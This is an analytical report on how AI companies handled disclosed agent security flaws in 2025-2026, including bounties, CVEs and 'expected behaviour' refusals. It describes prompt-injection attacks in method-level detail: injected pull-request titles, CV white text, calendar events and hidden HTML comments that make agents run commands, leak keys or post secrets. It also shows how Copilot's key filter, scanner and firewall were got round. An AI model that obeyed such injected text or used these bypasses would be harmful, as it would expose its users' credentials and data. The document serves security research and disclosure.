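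Other companies' products had the same weakness. In September 2026 the security firm Forever Security showed that one extension with two common permissions could take over the AI assistants in five products. The Hacker News' *One Extension Could Hijack AI Assistants* (2026) lists what each maker paid for the report: $7,000 each for Chrome and Comet, $5,000 for Edge, $900 for Opera Neon and $600 for Claude for Chrome. Some of the differences make sense, because the extension could turn on the camera in Chrome and read files in both Chrome and Comet. But in Edge, as in Claude for Chrome, it could only control the agent, and Microsoft paid about eight times as much as Anthropic.

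### The arguments for and against release

Anthropic argued in August 2025 that it needed real users to test the extension because its own tests couldn't reproduce how people browse or what attackers would invent. A pilot with 1,000 volunteers limits the harm while the company learns. Anthropic says it now trains its models on a growing library of attacks from automated attackers, outside testers and monitoring of real use, and falling attack success rates suggest that this works. But it hasn't said how much of the library came from real use, and hired testers supplied the attacks in its hardest test. The argument therefore supports the pilot better than the wider release that followed. Borah says ShadowPrompt exposed three million people, months before Anthropic considered the extension ready for general release.

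The makers also point to user control. A customer can approve each action, keep the agent off certain sites or, in Atlas, run it logged out. Blocking sites and running logged out work even when the model is fooled. Approval is weaker because people get tired of being asked. LayerX also found that ClaudeBleed could answer some of Claude's questions for the user by repeatedly sending "yes".

Willison (2025) opposed the release on the day of the pilot. He called 11.2 per cent "a catastrophic failure rate" and found it hard to imagine how releasing such an agent could be a good idea without completely reliable protection. His objection doesn't depend on the exact number, though Anthropic could fairly reply that it had measured that rate with approvals turned off, which it didn't recommend. The objection fits the view of David C at the National Cyber Security Centre, who said that the weakness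 may never be fully removed and that a system which can't tolerate the remaining risk may be a bad use for a language model. In December 2025 Gartner advised companies to block AI browsers for now.

If David C is right, there will never be a complete fix, and companies have to decide how much a hijacked agent can reach. By that measure, an agent that compares prices while logged out is easy to justify. One that reads email from strangers and can also open the user's bank, files and work accounts is much harder to justify, whatever its success rate in tests. Most of the makers sold agents with this broader access and left it to customers to restrict it.

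### The position in late 2026

In August 2026 Anthropic made Claude for Chrome generally available. A year earlier it had said it wanted attack rates "much closer to zero" before doing so, and it had achieved that on its own tests. Every paying subscriber already had access, so the main change was that Claude now approves actions it considers safe without asking the user, after a classifier has compared each one with the user's request. The classifier doesn't get tired as people do, but it can make the same mistake for every customer at once. Users can turn off automatic approval.

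That same month, Zenity demonstrated attacks on Claude for Chrome, Gemini in Chrome, Comet, Atlas and Edge at the Black Hat security conference, according to CTech's *Israeli researchers uncover zero-click attacks targeting AI browsers*. Borah writes that a single request to summarise an inbox made Claude leak the user's email, share their Google Drive and hand over their Slack and X accounts. According to Zenity, some makers patched quickly, while others treated the behaviour as intended.

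Malicious browser extensions could also reach an agent outside the browser. Dispatch, an Anthropic feature for sending tasks from a phone to Claude's desktop program, accepted tasks from the claude.ai website too. Forever Security showed that a malicious extension could use the site to make Claude install software on the computer. Claude asked for permission first, but the requests appeared on the page the extension controlled, and its script clicked "Allow". The Hacker News' *Malicious Browser Extensions Could Use Claude Dispatch to Run Code* (2026) gives the researchers' timeline. They reported the flaw on 14 May. Five days later Anthropic accepted it as valid but closed the report as a duplicate of a flaw it had found itself. In October it told them it planned to retire Dispatch by the end of the month. In early November the researchers said the attack still worked, and Anthropic was telling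 existing users on its help page that they could keep using Dispatch for now.

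## October 2025 to April 2026: flaws paid for but not announced

Anthropic, Google and GitHub (owned by Microsoft) accepted and paid for reports from Aonan Guan, a security engineer, that their agents could leak passwords and access keys, but they told their customers almost nothing. Guan (2026) published his account on 15 April in *Comment And Control Prompt Injection Credential Theft Claude Code Gemini Cli Github*, quoting some of the companies' replies. Lyons (2026) reports in *Agents hooked into GitHub can steal creds* that none of the three companies answered questions from The Register.

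All three agents work with GitHub Actions, a service that runs programs automatically when something happens in a project, such as a stranger filing an issue or opening a pull request (a proposed change to the code). The programs often need access keys, which the project's owners store as "secrets". An agent run this way reads text from strangers, holds keys and can post on GitHub, so it has the whole lethal trifecta. The attacker doesn't need a server to receive the stolen data, because the agent publishes it on GitHub.

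### Three reports

Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review checks pull requests for security flaws. It copied the title of each pull request straight into Claude's prompt, didn't restrict Claude's tools, and passed Claude every key the program had. Guan put commands in a title, and Claude ran them and posted the output in a comment as a "security finding". An attacker could then change the title back to something like "fix typo", close the pull request and delete the comment.

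Guan reported this in October 2025. Anthropic asked whether the attack could also steal keys, and he showed that it could. Anthropic then raised the flaw's severity score from 9.3 to 9.4 and paid him $100 in November. It blocked one command, which lists running programs and can reveal their keys. It also updated the documentation, which now says that the tool "is not hardened against prompt injection attacks" and should review only trusted pull requests.

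Guan points out that Claude could read the same keys from system files without the blocked command. He told SecurityWeek that he hadn't attempted a full bypass after the fix (*Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection*), so this gap is likely but not demonstrated. The score of 9.4 also applies to a setup that is less secure than GitHub's default. By default, GitHub withholds secrets from pull requests that outsiders send from their own copy of a project, and the attack works only if the project has changed this setting. Guan says such projects exist but doesn't estimate how many.

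Guan and researchers from Johns Hopkins University then tested Google's Gemini CLI Action, which answers GitHub issues. They added a fake "trusted content" section with text allowing Gemini to share keys, and Gemini posted its own key in a public comment. Google paid $1,337. Guan told SecurityWeek that Google's fix was to add more instructions to Gemini's prompt. Gemini kept the same tools, so an attacker who gets past the new instructions can do as much damage as before.

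GitHub's Copilot Agent was better protected. A developer assigns it an issue, and it writes the code and opens a pull request. Guan hid his instructions in an HTML comment, which GitHub doesn't display, so the developer saw only a harmless request. GitHub had added three safeguards against theft, and he got past each one:

- A filter removed keys from the commands Copilot ran, but not from other programs on the same machine. Copilot could list those programs together with their keys.
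- A scanner looked for keys in the code before Copilot uploaded it. It recognised them by their first few letters, so simple encoding hid them.
- A firewall limited which sites Copilot could contact. GitHub itself had to be on the approved list, and Copilot uploaded the keys there as part of its pull request.

GitHub first closed the report, saying it had been unable to reproduce the problem, which it called a known issue without significant risk. Guan replied with the filter's code, taken from Copilot's program, as evidence that GitHub had meant to prevent the problem. GitHub reopened the report and paid $500 in March 2026. It called the problem an "architectural limitation" and said it was exploring further restrictions.

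The table shows what each company had done by the day Guan published. A dash marks an unknown value.

| Agent | Reported | First answer | Severity | Payment | Change | Advisory or CVE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code Security Review | October 2025 | Asked for proof that keys could leak | 9.4 | $100 | One command blocked, documentation updated | None |
| Gemini CLI Action | – | – | – | $1,337 | Instructions added to the prompt | None |
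| Copilot Agent | – | Closed as a known issue | – | $500 | Restrictions under consideration | None |

After paying Guan, GitHub had at least two weeks to warn customers before he did, and Anthropic had about five months.

The payments seem low for the severity of the flaws. Anthropic paid $100 for a flaw it scored 9.4 out of 10. In May 2026 its public bounty rules set the same amount for reports that lead only to a change in documentation. Guan's report had also led Anthropic to change the code, though only to block one command.

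### A team that keeps an old version

A project that uses Claude Code Security Review names the version it wants in a settings file. Careful teams often "pin" an exact version so that tampering with a later version can't affect them. But they also miss later fixes until they upgrade.

Suppose a team pinned the tool's version in September 2025 and lets outside pull requests use the team's secrets. Anthropic blocks the dangerous command in November, but the team's copy doesn't change. The team relies on a scanner that checks its software against the list of CVEs, and the scanner finds no match, so it reports no problem. The new warning is in the documentation, which the team read when it installed the tool and has no reason to read again. If an outsider then steals a key and deletes the traces, the team may see only a closed pull request called "fix typo".

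This is plausible, because Guan told Lyons that he knew "for sure" some users had pinned a vulnerable version. Neither of them has reported any actual thefts.

A CVE would have prompted this team to look at the tool, but upgrading alone would have helped little because the new version blocks only one command. The team also needed to know not to let the agent review strangers' pull requests until a maintainer had approved them. Anthropic's documentation recommends this, and an advisory could have repeated the advice to people who already had the tool.

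### EchoLeak had a CVE

The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties, then kept quiet* attributes the silence to the lack of an established framework for disclosing flaws in agents. It describes prompt injection as a grey area because the flaw stems from how a model behaves and the available fixes are partial. This explanation is incomplete, since CVEs for such flaws are not rare.

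Microsoft had issued a CVE and an advisory for EchoLeak in June 2025, even though customers did not have to install anything. Five months later, Anthropic gave Guan's flaw a severity score slightly above EchoLeak's 9.3 but did not issue a CVE or an advisory, even though some customers had to act.

Flaws are even easier to announce in software that customers install. GCVE's *CWE 1427* includes a prompt injection flaw in GitLab, a code-hosting product, that could expose a private issue. The record lists the exact versions affected, so a customer on 17.8.1 can see that 17.8.2 fixes the flaw. CIRCL's *Common Weakness Enumeration* shows that prompt injection has its own entry, CWE-1427, in the standard catalogue of software weaknesses.

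Anthropic's products had CVEs too. Its coding agent, Claude Code, received one in 2025 for the name look-ups that Rehberger had found. AKAOMA's *anthropic CVE Vulnerabilities & Metrics* counted 27 CVEs associated with the company by 12 May 2026, the earliest from August 2025. The Next Web's article mentions three CVEs in an Anthropic tool that connects models to code projects. When Guan reported his flaw, Anthropic therefore knew how to get a CVE for an agent.

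The programme's rules don't exclude agents either. A CVE Numbering Authority is an organisation that may assign CVEs, usually for its own products. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) forbid these authorities to decide whether to assign a CVE based only on the type of technology, and name cloud services and artificial intelligence as examples. *CVE CNA Workshop Meeting Notes 2024* (2024) had already summarised this position as "Open season on cloud! And AI! Anything!"

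NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* makes the reasonable, narrower argument stated in its title. A model that sometimes follows the wrong instruction has no single line of code to repair, and a separate CVE for every successful prompt would be useless. In October 2025, a working group on AI gave a similar view to the CVE Board (2025), which oversees the programme. The group was drafting guidance on when flaws such as prompt injection should get CVEs, and said most problems arise in applications of models. But Guan's flaws were in applications. Anthropic's program gave Claude keys and commands that a code reviewer doesn't need, and a programmer could remove them.

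Under the rules, getting past an inherently imperfect detector also normally isn't a vulnerability, unless its technique is fundamentally ineffective or the maker built it wrongly. Getting past Copilot's key scanner probably isn't a vulnerability, since no scanner recognises every encoding. The filter looks more like one, because it left the keys where Copilot could read them.

### Reasons for keeping quiet

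None of the companies has publicly explained why it published no advisory. The plausible reasons fit some of the three agents better than others.

One possible reason for not announcing a flaw is that customers don't need to do anything. This is mostly true of Copilot Agent, which runs on GitHub's machines, so GitHub can change it for everyone at once. The CVE Board had planned a panel on "no-action CVEs" for cloud services, so the value of such records was open to debate. But repairing the agent doesn't recover a stolen key. Guan advises customers to check whether issues they have already assigned to Copilot contained hidden comments, which they can only do if they know about the attack. The rules recommend publishing a flaw when people outside the company must act or assess their risk. That is clearly the case for the Claude and Gemini tools, which run in workflows that customers set up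 themselves.

A company may also have no version number to publish. The EchoLeak record had none, and the CVE rules allow a record to identify a product by date and provide a tag for products that exist only as hosted services. This was less of a problem for Anthropic, because it made its fix in one identifiable code change that every earlier copy lacks. But Anthropic couldn't honestly have listed any version as safe. The rules allow a CVE without a fix, but a scanner would then flag every version for as long as the weakness remained, and many teams would learn to ignore the warning.

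Fear of copycats is the best reason to delay announcing a flaw until it is repaired, and it still has some force afterwards if the repair is partial. An advisory for the Claude tool would have pointed attackers to a flaw they could probably still exploit, but it could have left out the attack itself. Anthropic had already stated in its documentation that the tool wasn't hardened, and the blocked command was visible in the project's code. An attacker who watched for code changes could therefore learn about the flaw sooner than a customer who relied on a scanner.

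Anthropic told Guan that the tool "is not designed to be hardened against prompt injection", which suggests another reason for not announcing the flaw. If the company never promised protection, it may not think a successful attack calls for an announcement. That would fit its earlier decisions on documented risks. But the position is odd for a tool meant to inspect code for attacks, and it is hard to reconcile with the flaw's score of 9.4.

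Haste to release products explains little about why the flaws were not announced, since a short advisory takes hardly any engineering time. Competition could still have discouraged announcements, because a company that is alone in announcing a flaw may look less safe than rivals with the same flaw. No evidence shows that this influenced any of the three companies, and Microsoft announced EchoLeak even though Copilot also had competitors.

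### Changes since April 2026

Anthropic has since become a CVE Numbering Authority, on 28 July 2026, according to Callahan (2026) in *Anthropic's CNA Designation Marks the Industrialization of Vulnerability Discovery*. It also advertised for a *Head of Vulnerability Disclosure & Security Community* to run that work and its disclosure programme "end to end", and SecurityWeek reports that Lindsey Cerkovnik has taken the job. Anthropic now has staff and a procedure for announcing flaws, but it isn't obliged to announce more of them, because the rules mostly recommend assigning a CVE and leave room for judgement. Two weeks before the designation, the flaws that Manifold had reported in Claude for Chrome still had no CVE or advisory.

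Revised rules took effect on 25 August, and two of the changes would help a researcher in Guan's position. If a numbering authority agrees that an unpublished flaw is a vulnerability but chooses not to assign a CVE, the researcher can now ask an authority of last resort to assign one without opening a formal dispute. Numbering authorities must also offer a way to request a CVE without terms that restrict its publication. Anthropic's bounty rules ask researchers to reveal nothing until the company agrees in writing, so Anthropic would need to offer a separate way to request a CVE or lose its right to decide first whether to assign one.

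Once a flaw is public, if the maker declines to assign a CVE or doesn't answer within 72 hours, a higher authority in the programme must decide whether the flaw qualifies. The 2024 rules already limited how long the maker had to decide first, and a third party later issued a CVE for a flaw in Cursor. Outsiders could therefore have asked for CVEs for all three of Guan's flaws after 15 April.

Most of the programme's recent work on AI concerns the large number of flaws that AI models find in other software. More than 700 people registered for its forum on the subject on 30 July. The CVE Program (2026) recorded worries about duplicates, false reports and overworked maintainers, but no clear consensus on broader changes. The CVE Program's *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot* invites leading AI companies to assign CVEs to flaws their models discover. Participants are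 expected to assign a CVE to every qualifying flaw they make public, whatever its severity. If they applied that standard to their own agents, a flaw scored 9.4 would get a CVE.

Researchers kept finding the same weakness. Microsoft discovered that another Anthropic tool, the Claude Code GitHub Action, could expose secrets when it processed untrusted text. In August, eSecurity Planet's *Black Hat 2026* (2026) reported attacks on Claude Code, Gemini CLI and OpenAI's Codex in the companies' own GitHub projects. In Anthropic's case, an attacker could run programs and steal keys with a single GitHub issue. The companies had shipped similar default settings to their customers, who could be exposed in the same way.

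## December 2025 to April 2026: reports declined as expected behaviour

Guan was paid for his reports, but that winter companies declined reports from other researchers who had found flaws in agents. A report about Notion AI was marked not applicable. Anthropic said that an attack on Claude's desktop program fell outside its threat model (a company's statement of which attacks its product should withstand), and it called a risky feature of MCP expected behaviour. In all three cases, whether the refusal was justified depends largely on what the user had actually agreed to.

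### Notion AI

Notion sells software for shared documents, with an AI assistant that can edit them. In *Notion AI*, PromptArmor, a security firm that monitors companies' AI suppliers, describes how a job applicant could use the assistant to steal an employer's hiring notes. The applicant hides an injection in a CV as tiny white text under a white image. The employer uploads the CV and asks Notion AI to update the hiring tracker. The injection makes the assistant copy the tracker's text into a web address on the applicant's server, then insert an image with that address into the document.

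As a safeguard, Notion warned the user about the unfamiliar site and asked whether to trust it. But Notion saved the assistant's edit before asking, so the user's browser had already tried to load the image and sent the text to the applicant's server, even if the user then answered no. In PromptArmor's test, the text included salary expectations and feedback on candidates.

PromptArmor reported the flaw on 24 December 2025 through HackerOne, a company that runs bug bounties for other companies. A reviewer acknowledged the report that day and asked for a different format, which PromptArmor supplied. On 29 December the report was closed as "Not Applicable". PromptArmor published on 7 January 2026, 14 days after reporting. Notion contacted PromptArmor the same day and deployed a fix that night.

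According to PromptArmor, Notion said that HackerOne's staff had apparently triaged the report before it reached Notion. Low Orbit Security's *Radar #17* (2026), a weekly newsletter, also says that Notion fixed the flaw after publication. If Notion's explanation is right, HackerOne's staff rejected a flaw that Notion's staff then needed less than a day to fix. The case would then be better evidence of the risk of letting another company filter reports than of Notion's own attitude to prompt injection, about which it reveals little.

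PromptArmor doesn't quote a reason for the rejection. The reviewer may have seen the warning and assumed that it worked. But Notion lists user approval for suspicious links among its protections against prompt injection, and PromptArmor had shown that this approval came too late. The Decoder had also already described an attack in which hidden text in an uploaded PDF made Notion's agent send client data to an outside server through its web search tool.

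PromptArmor took a risk by publishing an unfixed flaw, and its timeline shows no attempt to reach Notion another way after the rejection. But the practice is common, and Project Zero also publishes flaws that a company declines to fix. Customers were exposed to a published attack for less than a day. PromptArmor had also found that Notion's email-drafting assistant could leak data through images, but it records a fix only for the flaw in document edits.

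### Claude Desktop Extensions

On 9 February 2026 LayerX published an attack that starts with a calendar entry. Claude's desktop program supports extensions, which are MCP servers that a user can install with one click. According to LayerX's *Claude Desktop Extensions Exposes Over 10,000 Users to Remote Code Execution Vulnerability*, these extensions run without a sandbox and can read any file, run commands and use stored passwords. Browser extensions, by contrast, run in a sandbox, a restricted environment that keeps them away from the rest of the computer.

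LayerX's example used Google Calendar and Desktop Commander, an extension that runs commands. The user asked Claude to check the latest events and "take care of it". An event titled "Task Management" contained plain instructions to download a project from GitHub and run its build file. Claude did both without asking for confirmation. An attacker could presumably plant such an event by sending an invitation, as Zenity did in its attack on Comet.

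LayerX argues that a human assistant would have understood the request as one about scheduling. That is less obvious when the event reads like a to-do list, and a user who keeps tasks in a calendar might want Claude to do what it did. The danger is that the program let calendar text direct a tool that runs commands, no matter who wrote the text.

Anthropic declined to fix this. It described the feature as a local development tool whose users choose which servers to run and what those servers may do, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *New Zero-Click Flaw in Claude Desktop Extensions, Anthropic Declines Fix*. A spokesperson added that the victim must have installed the tools on purpose and "granted permission to run them without prompts".

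Both accounts can be true. LayerX saw no confirmation request, and Anthropic's reply implies that Claude would have asked if the user hadn't turned the requests off. The two companies disagree about what the user's permission covers. A user who lets Claude read a calendar and run commands has approved two tools, but may never have considered that anyone who can write in the calendar can now reach the command tool. LayerX wants Claude to get explicit consent at least once before data passes between the two tools.

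Anthropic also advised people to be as careful with MCP servers as with any other software they install. This is good advice against malicious extensions, but it wouldn't have helped here, because Desktop Commander did what its users install it to do and the malicious text came from the calendar. Claude could ask for permission again before running a command whenever it had just read something an outsider might have written, even if the user had approved the tool. This would follow the rule of thumb David C relayed about lowering a model's privileges, but it would also interrupt people who had turned off permission requests because they found them annoying.

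### What a score of 10.0 assumes

LayerX gave the flaw a CVSS score of 10.0, the maximum. Its researcher Roy Paz told Infosecurity Magazine that he assigned the score himself, using versions 3.0 and 4.0 of the standard. Under version 3, a flaw that an attacker can reach over a network without a login gets 10.0 only if the scorer also decides that the attack is easy, needs no action by the victim and does damage beyond the flawed program.

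Paz's answer that the victim need not act is debatable, because the user has to ask Claude to deal with the calendar. Counting that request as an action lowers the score to 9.6. Also rating the attack as difficult, because the victim must have a command tool that runs without prompts, lowers it to 8.3, which is still "high". Microsoft set a precedent for Paz's answer when it scored EchoLeak as needing no action by the victim, even though an employee had to ask Copilot a question.

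CVSS measures how bad an attack is for someone with the vulnerable setup, not how many people have that setup. LayerX counted 50 affected extensions and more than 10,000 active users, but didn't estimate how many of those users had also connected a calendar and turned off the prompts for a command tool. The number of people this attack could reach may be much smaller.

LayerX reported no fix when it published, and Anthropic announced none in its reply the next day. LayerX advised against using MCP connectors on any system where security matters. Paz called for "shared responsibility", in which makers and customers each know which parts of an AI tool they must secure. The Model Context Protocol project's security group now lists labels for the trust and sensitivity of tools among its topics. Such labels could eventually help a program detect when text from a calendar is about to reach a tool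 that runs commands.

### How MCP starts a local program

The third refusal concerned the protocol that these extensions use. OX Security published its findings on 15 April 2026, the same day as Guan. It had first contacted Anthropic on 7 January, according to flyingpenguin's *Ox Security Report*, a blog post whose author promotes his own, more restrictive agent software.

MCP can connect a model to a tool on another machine or on the same one. For tools on the same machine, it has a method called stdio. The product starts the tool by running a command named in its settings, and the two programs then exchange text messages. Most programmers handle this with a software development kit (SDK), ready-made code that Anthropic publishes for ten programming languages. Code reproduced by Cantina, another security firm, shows that the Python version takes the command from the settings and passes it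 directly to the function that starts programs.

The SDK runs the command without first checking that it will start an MCP server. If someone enters a command that deletes files, the SDK deletes them and then returns an error because no server has answered. This does no harm as long as only the product's programmer or owner can choose the command. OX looked for products that let other people choose it.

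The researchers came across the problem in GPT Researcher, a research agent that let users enter their own MCP settings. According to ITPro's *AI agents using Anthropic MCP could be a vector*, they first blamed an MCP component made by LangChain, then traced the behaviour to Anthropic's code.

Several other products had a web page for MCP settings that accepted any command. LangFlow, an IBM-owned program for building AI workflows, gave a session token to any visitor, so a stranger could take over the server without logging in. OX Security's *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains* counted over 915 LangFlow installations reachable from the internet. OX reported the flaw on 11 January, and LangFlow's maintainers first acknowledged it directly on 18 March, 66 days later.

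Letta AI and DocsGPT, two platforms for building agents, offered only remote connections on their web pages, but their servers still accepted stdio settings. An attacker could therefore alter the request on its way to the server and add a command. OX ran commands on Letta AI's production servers this way.

The attack on Windsurf, the coding tool whose maker left several researchers waiting in 2025, uses prompt injection. A user copies a harmless-looking prompt from a malicious website, and the site serves different text to Windsurf's agent. The agent adds a command to its own MCP settings, and Windsurf runs it without the user's approval.

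### Twelve CVEs

The table lists the affected products OX named and the status it gave each one. "Reported" means OX had told the maker but listed no patch. Some makers may have released fixes since. A dash marks an unknown value.

| Product | Who could choose the command | CVE | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent Zero | Anyone who could open its settings page | CVE-2026-30624 | Reported |
| Bisheng | Any registered user, with open registration | CVE-2026-33224 | Patched |
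| DocsGPT | Anyone who altered a request | CVE-2026-26015 | Patched |
| Fay | Anyone who could open its settings page | CVE-2026-30618 | Reported |
| Flowise | A user who got round its list of allowed commands | CVE-2026-40933 | – |
| GPT Researcher | Anyone who could open its settings page, or a malicious website | CVE-2025-65720 | Reported |
| Jaaz | Anyone who could reach it over a network | CVE-2026-30616 | Reported |
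| LangBot | A logged-in user | CVE-2026-54449 | – |
| Langchain-Chatchat | Anyone who could open its settings page | CVE-2026-30617 | Reported |
| LangFlow | Anyone who could open its settings page | None | – |
| Letta AI | A logged-in user who altered a request | None | Patched on its website |
| LiteLLM | A logged-in user | CVE-2026-30623 | Patched |
| Upsonic | A user who got round its list of allowed commands | CVE-2026-30625 | Warning added |
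| Windsurf | A malicious website | CVE-2026-30615 | Reported |

OX Security's *Anthropic design choice Exposes 150M+ Downloads and up to 200K Servers* lists ten CVEs but only nine different numbers, because it gives Jaaz the same number as Bisheng. OX Security's *MCP Supply Chain Advisory* gives Jaaz its own number and adds Flowise and LangBot, for a total of twelve. It also clarifies that the company behind DocsGPT had patched its website, but that the latest version customers could install was still vulnerable.

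The flaws are real, but the headline figures are OX's estimates. Flyingpenguin gives 73 million downloads for Anthropic's Python SDK, 57 million for LiteLLM and 22 million for FastMCP, a toolkit built on the SDK. The total of 152 million is probably the source of OX's "150M+". It may count some installations twice, because installing a program that depends on the SDK normally downloads the SDK too. Many of the downloads will also have gone into products that never let an outsider choose the command. OX found 7,374 vulnerable servers on the public internet and estimated that there could be as many as 200,000.

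### The companies' replies

Anthropic told OX that running the command was an explicit part of how stdio works and that "this design does represent a secure default". ITPro quotes a second reason, that the attack needs the user's explicit permission to change a file. That reason applies to coding agents, which normally ask before they edit their MCP settings, but not to LangFlow, where a stranger could enter the command without any user having a chance to refuse.

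Other companies responded similarly. Google called the problem in Gemini CLI a known issue, with no CVE and no fix planned soon. Cursor said its behaviour was by design because the user must accept any change to the settings file. According to BDTechTalks' *The 'by design' security flaw of Model Context Protocol (MCP)*, Microsoft also said the behaviour was by design, and makers of coding tools argued that users must decide which projects to trust. LangChain said application developers must check input from untrusted sources.

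OX accepts that every coding tool it tested except Windsurf asked the user for approval at least once, but objects that people may approve the change without knowing what is in it. Some maintainers also pointed out that their products run the command inside a sandbox. OX concedes that this protects other customers' data, though an attacker could still use the machine for free computing power or to hide the origin of other attacks.

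Google, Microsoft and Cursor all compete with Anthropic in coding tools, but nothing in their replies suggests that any of them saw an advantage in being stricter. Anthropic couldn't have decided the matter entirely alone, because it had given MCP to the Linux Foundation in December 2025, a month before OX's report. But it still maintained the SDKs, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's Model Context Protocol includes a critical remote code execution vulnerability*, and OX wanted the change made there.

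### Would a safer default help?

The purpose of stdio is to start a program. A local MCP server is a program, so anyone who can choose which server to start can run code on the machine, whatever the SDK does. A software developer who commented on the Tom's Hardware article pointed out that if the SDK allowed only certain launch commands, an attacker could use a permitted one to start a malicious server that contains the harmful code. ARMO, a security company, adds that MCP is one of many ways settings on a programmer's computer can start a program.

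OX's own results support part of this argument. Flowise and Upsonic had both limited users to a short list of allowed commands, but one command on each list has an option that runs any other command. Flyingpenguin concludes that applications can't solve the problem and that Anthropic must. But CSO Online's *RCE by design* reports that one of OX's proposals was for the SDKs to block risky programs such as command shells by default. A similar trick would probably get past that list too, because a programming language like Python can do nearly everything the blocked programs do, and MCP servers are often written in it.

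OX proposed better ideas. One was to have the programmer register the permitted commands and their options in advance, and let outside input only pick from that list. A visitor to a web page could then choose "calendar server" but couldn't enter a command. Another was to have the SDK refuse to run arbitrary commands until the programmer turns on a setting whose name makes the danger obvious. Moshe Siman Tov Bustan, who leads OX's research team, told BDTechTalks that this would keep all of MCP's functions available to developers who want them.

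The SDK receives a command as text, with nothing to show whether the programmer wrote it or a stranger typed it into a form, so it would have to require the setting for every command that isn't on a registered list. Programmers might soon copy the line that sets it from example code without thinking. Even so, a reviewer could search a product's code for that line, which is easier than tracing where every command comes from.

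A safer default would have helped some products much more than others. Letta AI and DocsGPT, the clearest cases, didn't offer stdio to their users, and an SDK that refused unregistered commands would probably have stopped both attacks. Windsurf would have gained little, because its users add their own MCP servers and it would therefore have had to allow arbitrary commands anyway. Its maker needed to stop the agent from changing its own settings without approval, as Cursor and the other coding tools already did.

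A default in the SDK also can't stop people from installing a malicious server. OX submitted a harmless test entry to 11 online directories of MCP servers, and nine published it. GitHub's directory rejected it. The directories would have to check what they list, as OX also proposed.

"Expected behaviour" therefore describes stdio accurately but does not fully answer OX. Other researchers had separately found five related flaws in 2025 and 2026, one of them in MCP Inspector, the project's own testing tool. When the project's developers and the makers of more than a dozen products all expose the same function to outsiders, a warning in the documentation is unlikely to be enough. The companies that blame application developers are right about who made each mistake, but Anthropic was best placed to make the mistake less common.

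### Changes since April 2026

Anthropic did update its security policy after OX's first report, advising people to use stdio components with caution. Model Context Protocol's *Security Policy* now says that the stdio transport "is not a sandbox" and refers to a list of intentional behaviours that don't count as vulnerabilities.

The project is more specific in its Model Context Protocol security guidance. It requires any product that lets users add a local server with one click to show them the exact command in full, mark it as potentially dangerous and get their explicit approval. It recommends running the server in a sandbox but doesn't require it, and it maintains that stdio "is not inherently vulnerable". Showing the command addresses OX's complaint that people approve changes they can't see. It would offer less protection on a server like LangFlow's, where the person approving the command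 could be the attacker.

The protocol still works the same way. For the version of 28 July 2026, Model Context Protocol's *stdio* (2026) specifies that the product starts the server as a program on the same machine, and it includes no list of permitted commands. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) lists several security improvements, such as stricter checks when a product logs in to a remote server, but none limits which command a product may run.

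Fear of breaking existing products doesn't fully explain this. The July version removed the opening exchange between a product and a server, along with the sessions that many remote servers relied on, and Model Context Protocol (2026) warned developers that the release would contain breaking changes. The maintainers were willing to make developers adapt so that remote servers would be easier to run. The same version introduced a formal process for retiring old features, with at least twelve months' notice. The project could phase in registered commands in a similar way, giving developers a year to list the programs their products need to start.

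## December 2025 to August 2026: the Cursor flaw, from report to repair

In December 2025, the security firm Mindgard reported a flaw in the code editor Cursor. On Windows, a user only had to open a project folder for Cursor to run an attacker's program. The attack needed no prompt injection or language model, and programmers had known the remedy for years. Cursor still took more than seven months to apply it. Anthropic had an argument for leaving stdio alone, but it is harder to find one for this delay.

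### A program named git.exe

Git is the program most developers use to track changes to their code, and on Windows its file is named git.exe. When a user opens a project, Cursor runs Git in the background to find the project's top folder. According to Mindgard's *Cursor 0day*, Cursor looked for git.exe in several places, including the project folder. An attacker could therefore name their own program git.exe and put it in a project, and Cursor would run it with the user's permissions.

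Mindgard demonstrated this with a copy of the Windows calculator renamed git.exe. Calculator windows opened without the user clicking or being asked anything, and more kept appearing while the project stayed open because Cursor calls Git repeatedly.

The cause may be a long-standing behavior of Windows software. When a program tries to run "git" without giving its location, Windows searches a series of folders, which can include the one the program is working in. Mindgard's founder, Peter Garraghan, told The Hacker News (2026) that this was more likely than a deliberate search by Cursor.

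The fix is to call Git by its full path and never look for it in the project folder. Mindgard's *Does This Sound Like an Acceptable Zero Day Response?* lists five other Git tools whose makers had already fixed variations of the flaw. The demonstration against one of them, Git Credential Manager Core, also used a renamed calculator.

### Seven months without an answer

Mindgard emailed its report to Cursor's published address for security reports on 15 December. After four weeks without a reply, Mindgard asked on LinkedIn whether anyone knew a contact at Cursor, and a commenter named the company's chief information security officer. The officer replied on 15 January, 31 days after the report, and explained that an automated system had failed to invite Mindgard to Cursor's private bug bounty programme on HackerOne.

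Mindgard submitted the report again that day. A reviewer closed it the next day as "informative" and out of scope. Mindgard objected, and HackerOne reproduced the attack and reopened the report the same day. Mindgard records no further answer from Cursor before publication.

| Date | Event | Days since report |
|---|---|---|
| 15 December 2025 | Mindgard emails the report | 0 |
| 15 January 2026 | Cursor's security chief replies; Mindgard resubmits | 31 |
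| 16 January | A reviewer closes the report; HackerOne reproduces the flaw and reopens it | 32 |
| 20 January | HackerOne confirms that Cursor has the report | 36 |
| 16 February, 3 March and 1 April | Mindgard asks for updates | 63, 78 and 107 |
| 17 March | Mindgard writes to Cursor's security chief | 92 |
| 1 June | Mindgard tells HackerOne that it intends to publish | 168 |
| 14 July | Mindgard publishes | 211 |
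| 17 July | VulnCheck, another security firm, publishes a CVE | 214 |
| 27 July to 13 August | Cursor releases version 3.13.25 | 224–241 |
| August | Cursor announces the repair | 229–259 |

Project Zero's 90-day disclosure deadline would have passed on 15 March, and Zero Day Initiative's 120-day deadline on 14 April. The failed invitation explains the first month of delay, but not the 179 days from when HackerOne reproduced the flaw to publication.

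Cursor kept releasing new versions throughout this period. Mindgard counts more than 70 in one passage and more than 197 in another, without explaining the difference. Cursor publishes both "stable" and "latest" versions, so one figure may omit builds that the other includes. Even 70 would be more than two a week, so Cursor had many chances to send customers a fix.

Mindgard's account has two gaps. Mindgard told HackerOne six weeks ahead that it would publish, but its timeline doesn't show a direct warning to Cursor, so Cursor may not have known the date. The last test it documents was on version 3.2.16 on 30 April, 75 days before publication, and it didn't show that the flaw was still in the version Cursor offered on 14 July.

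### Cursor's answer

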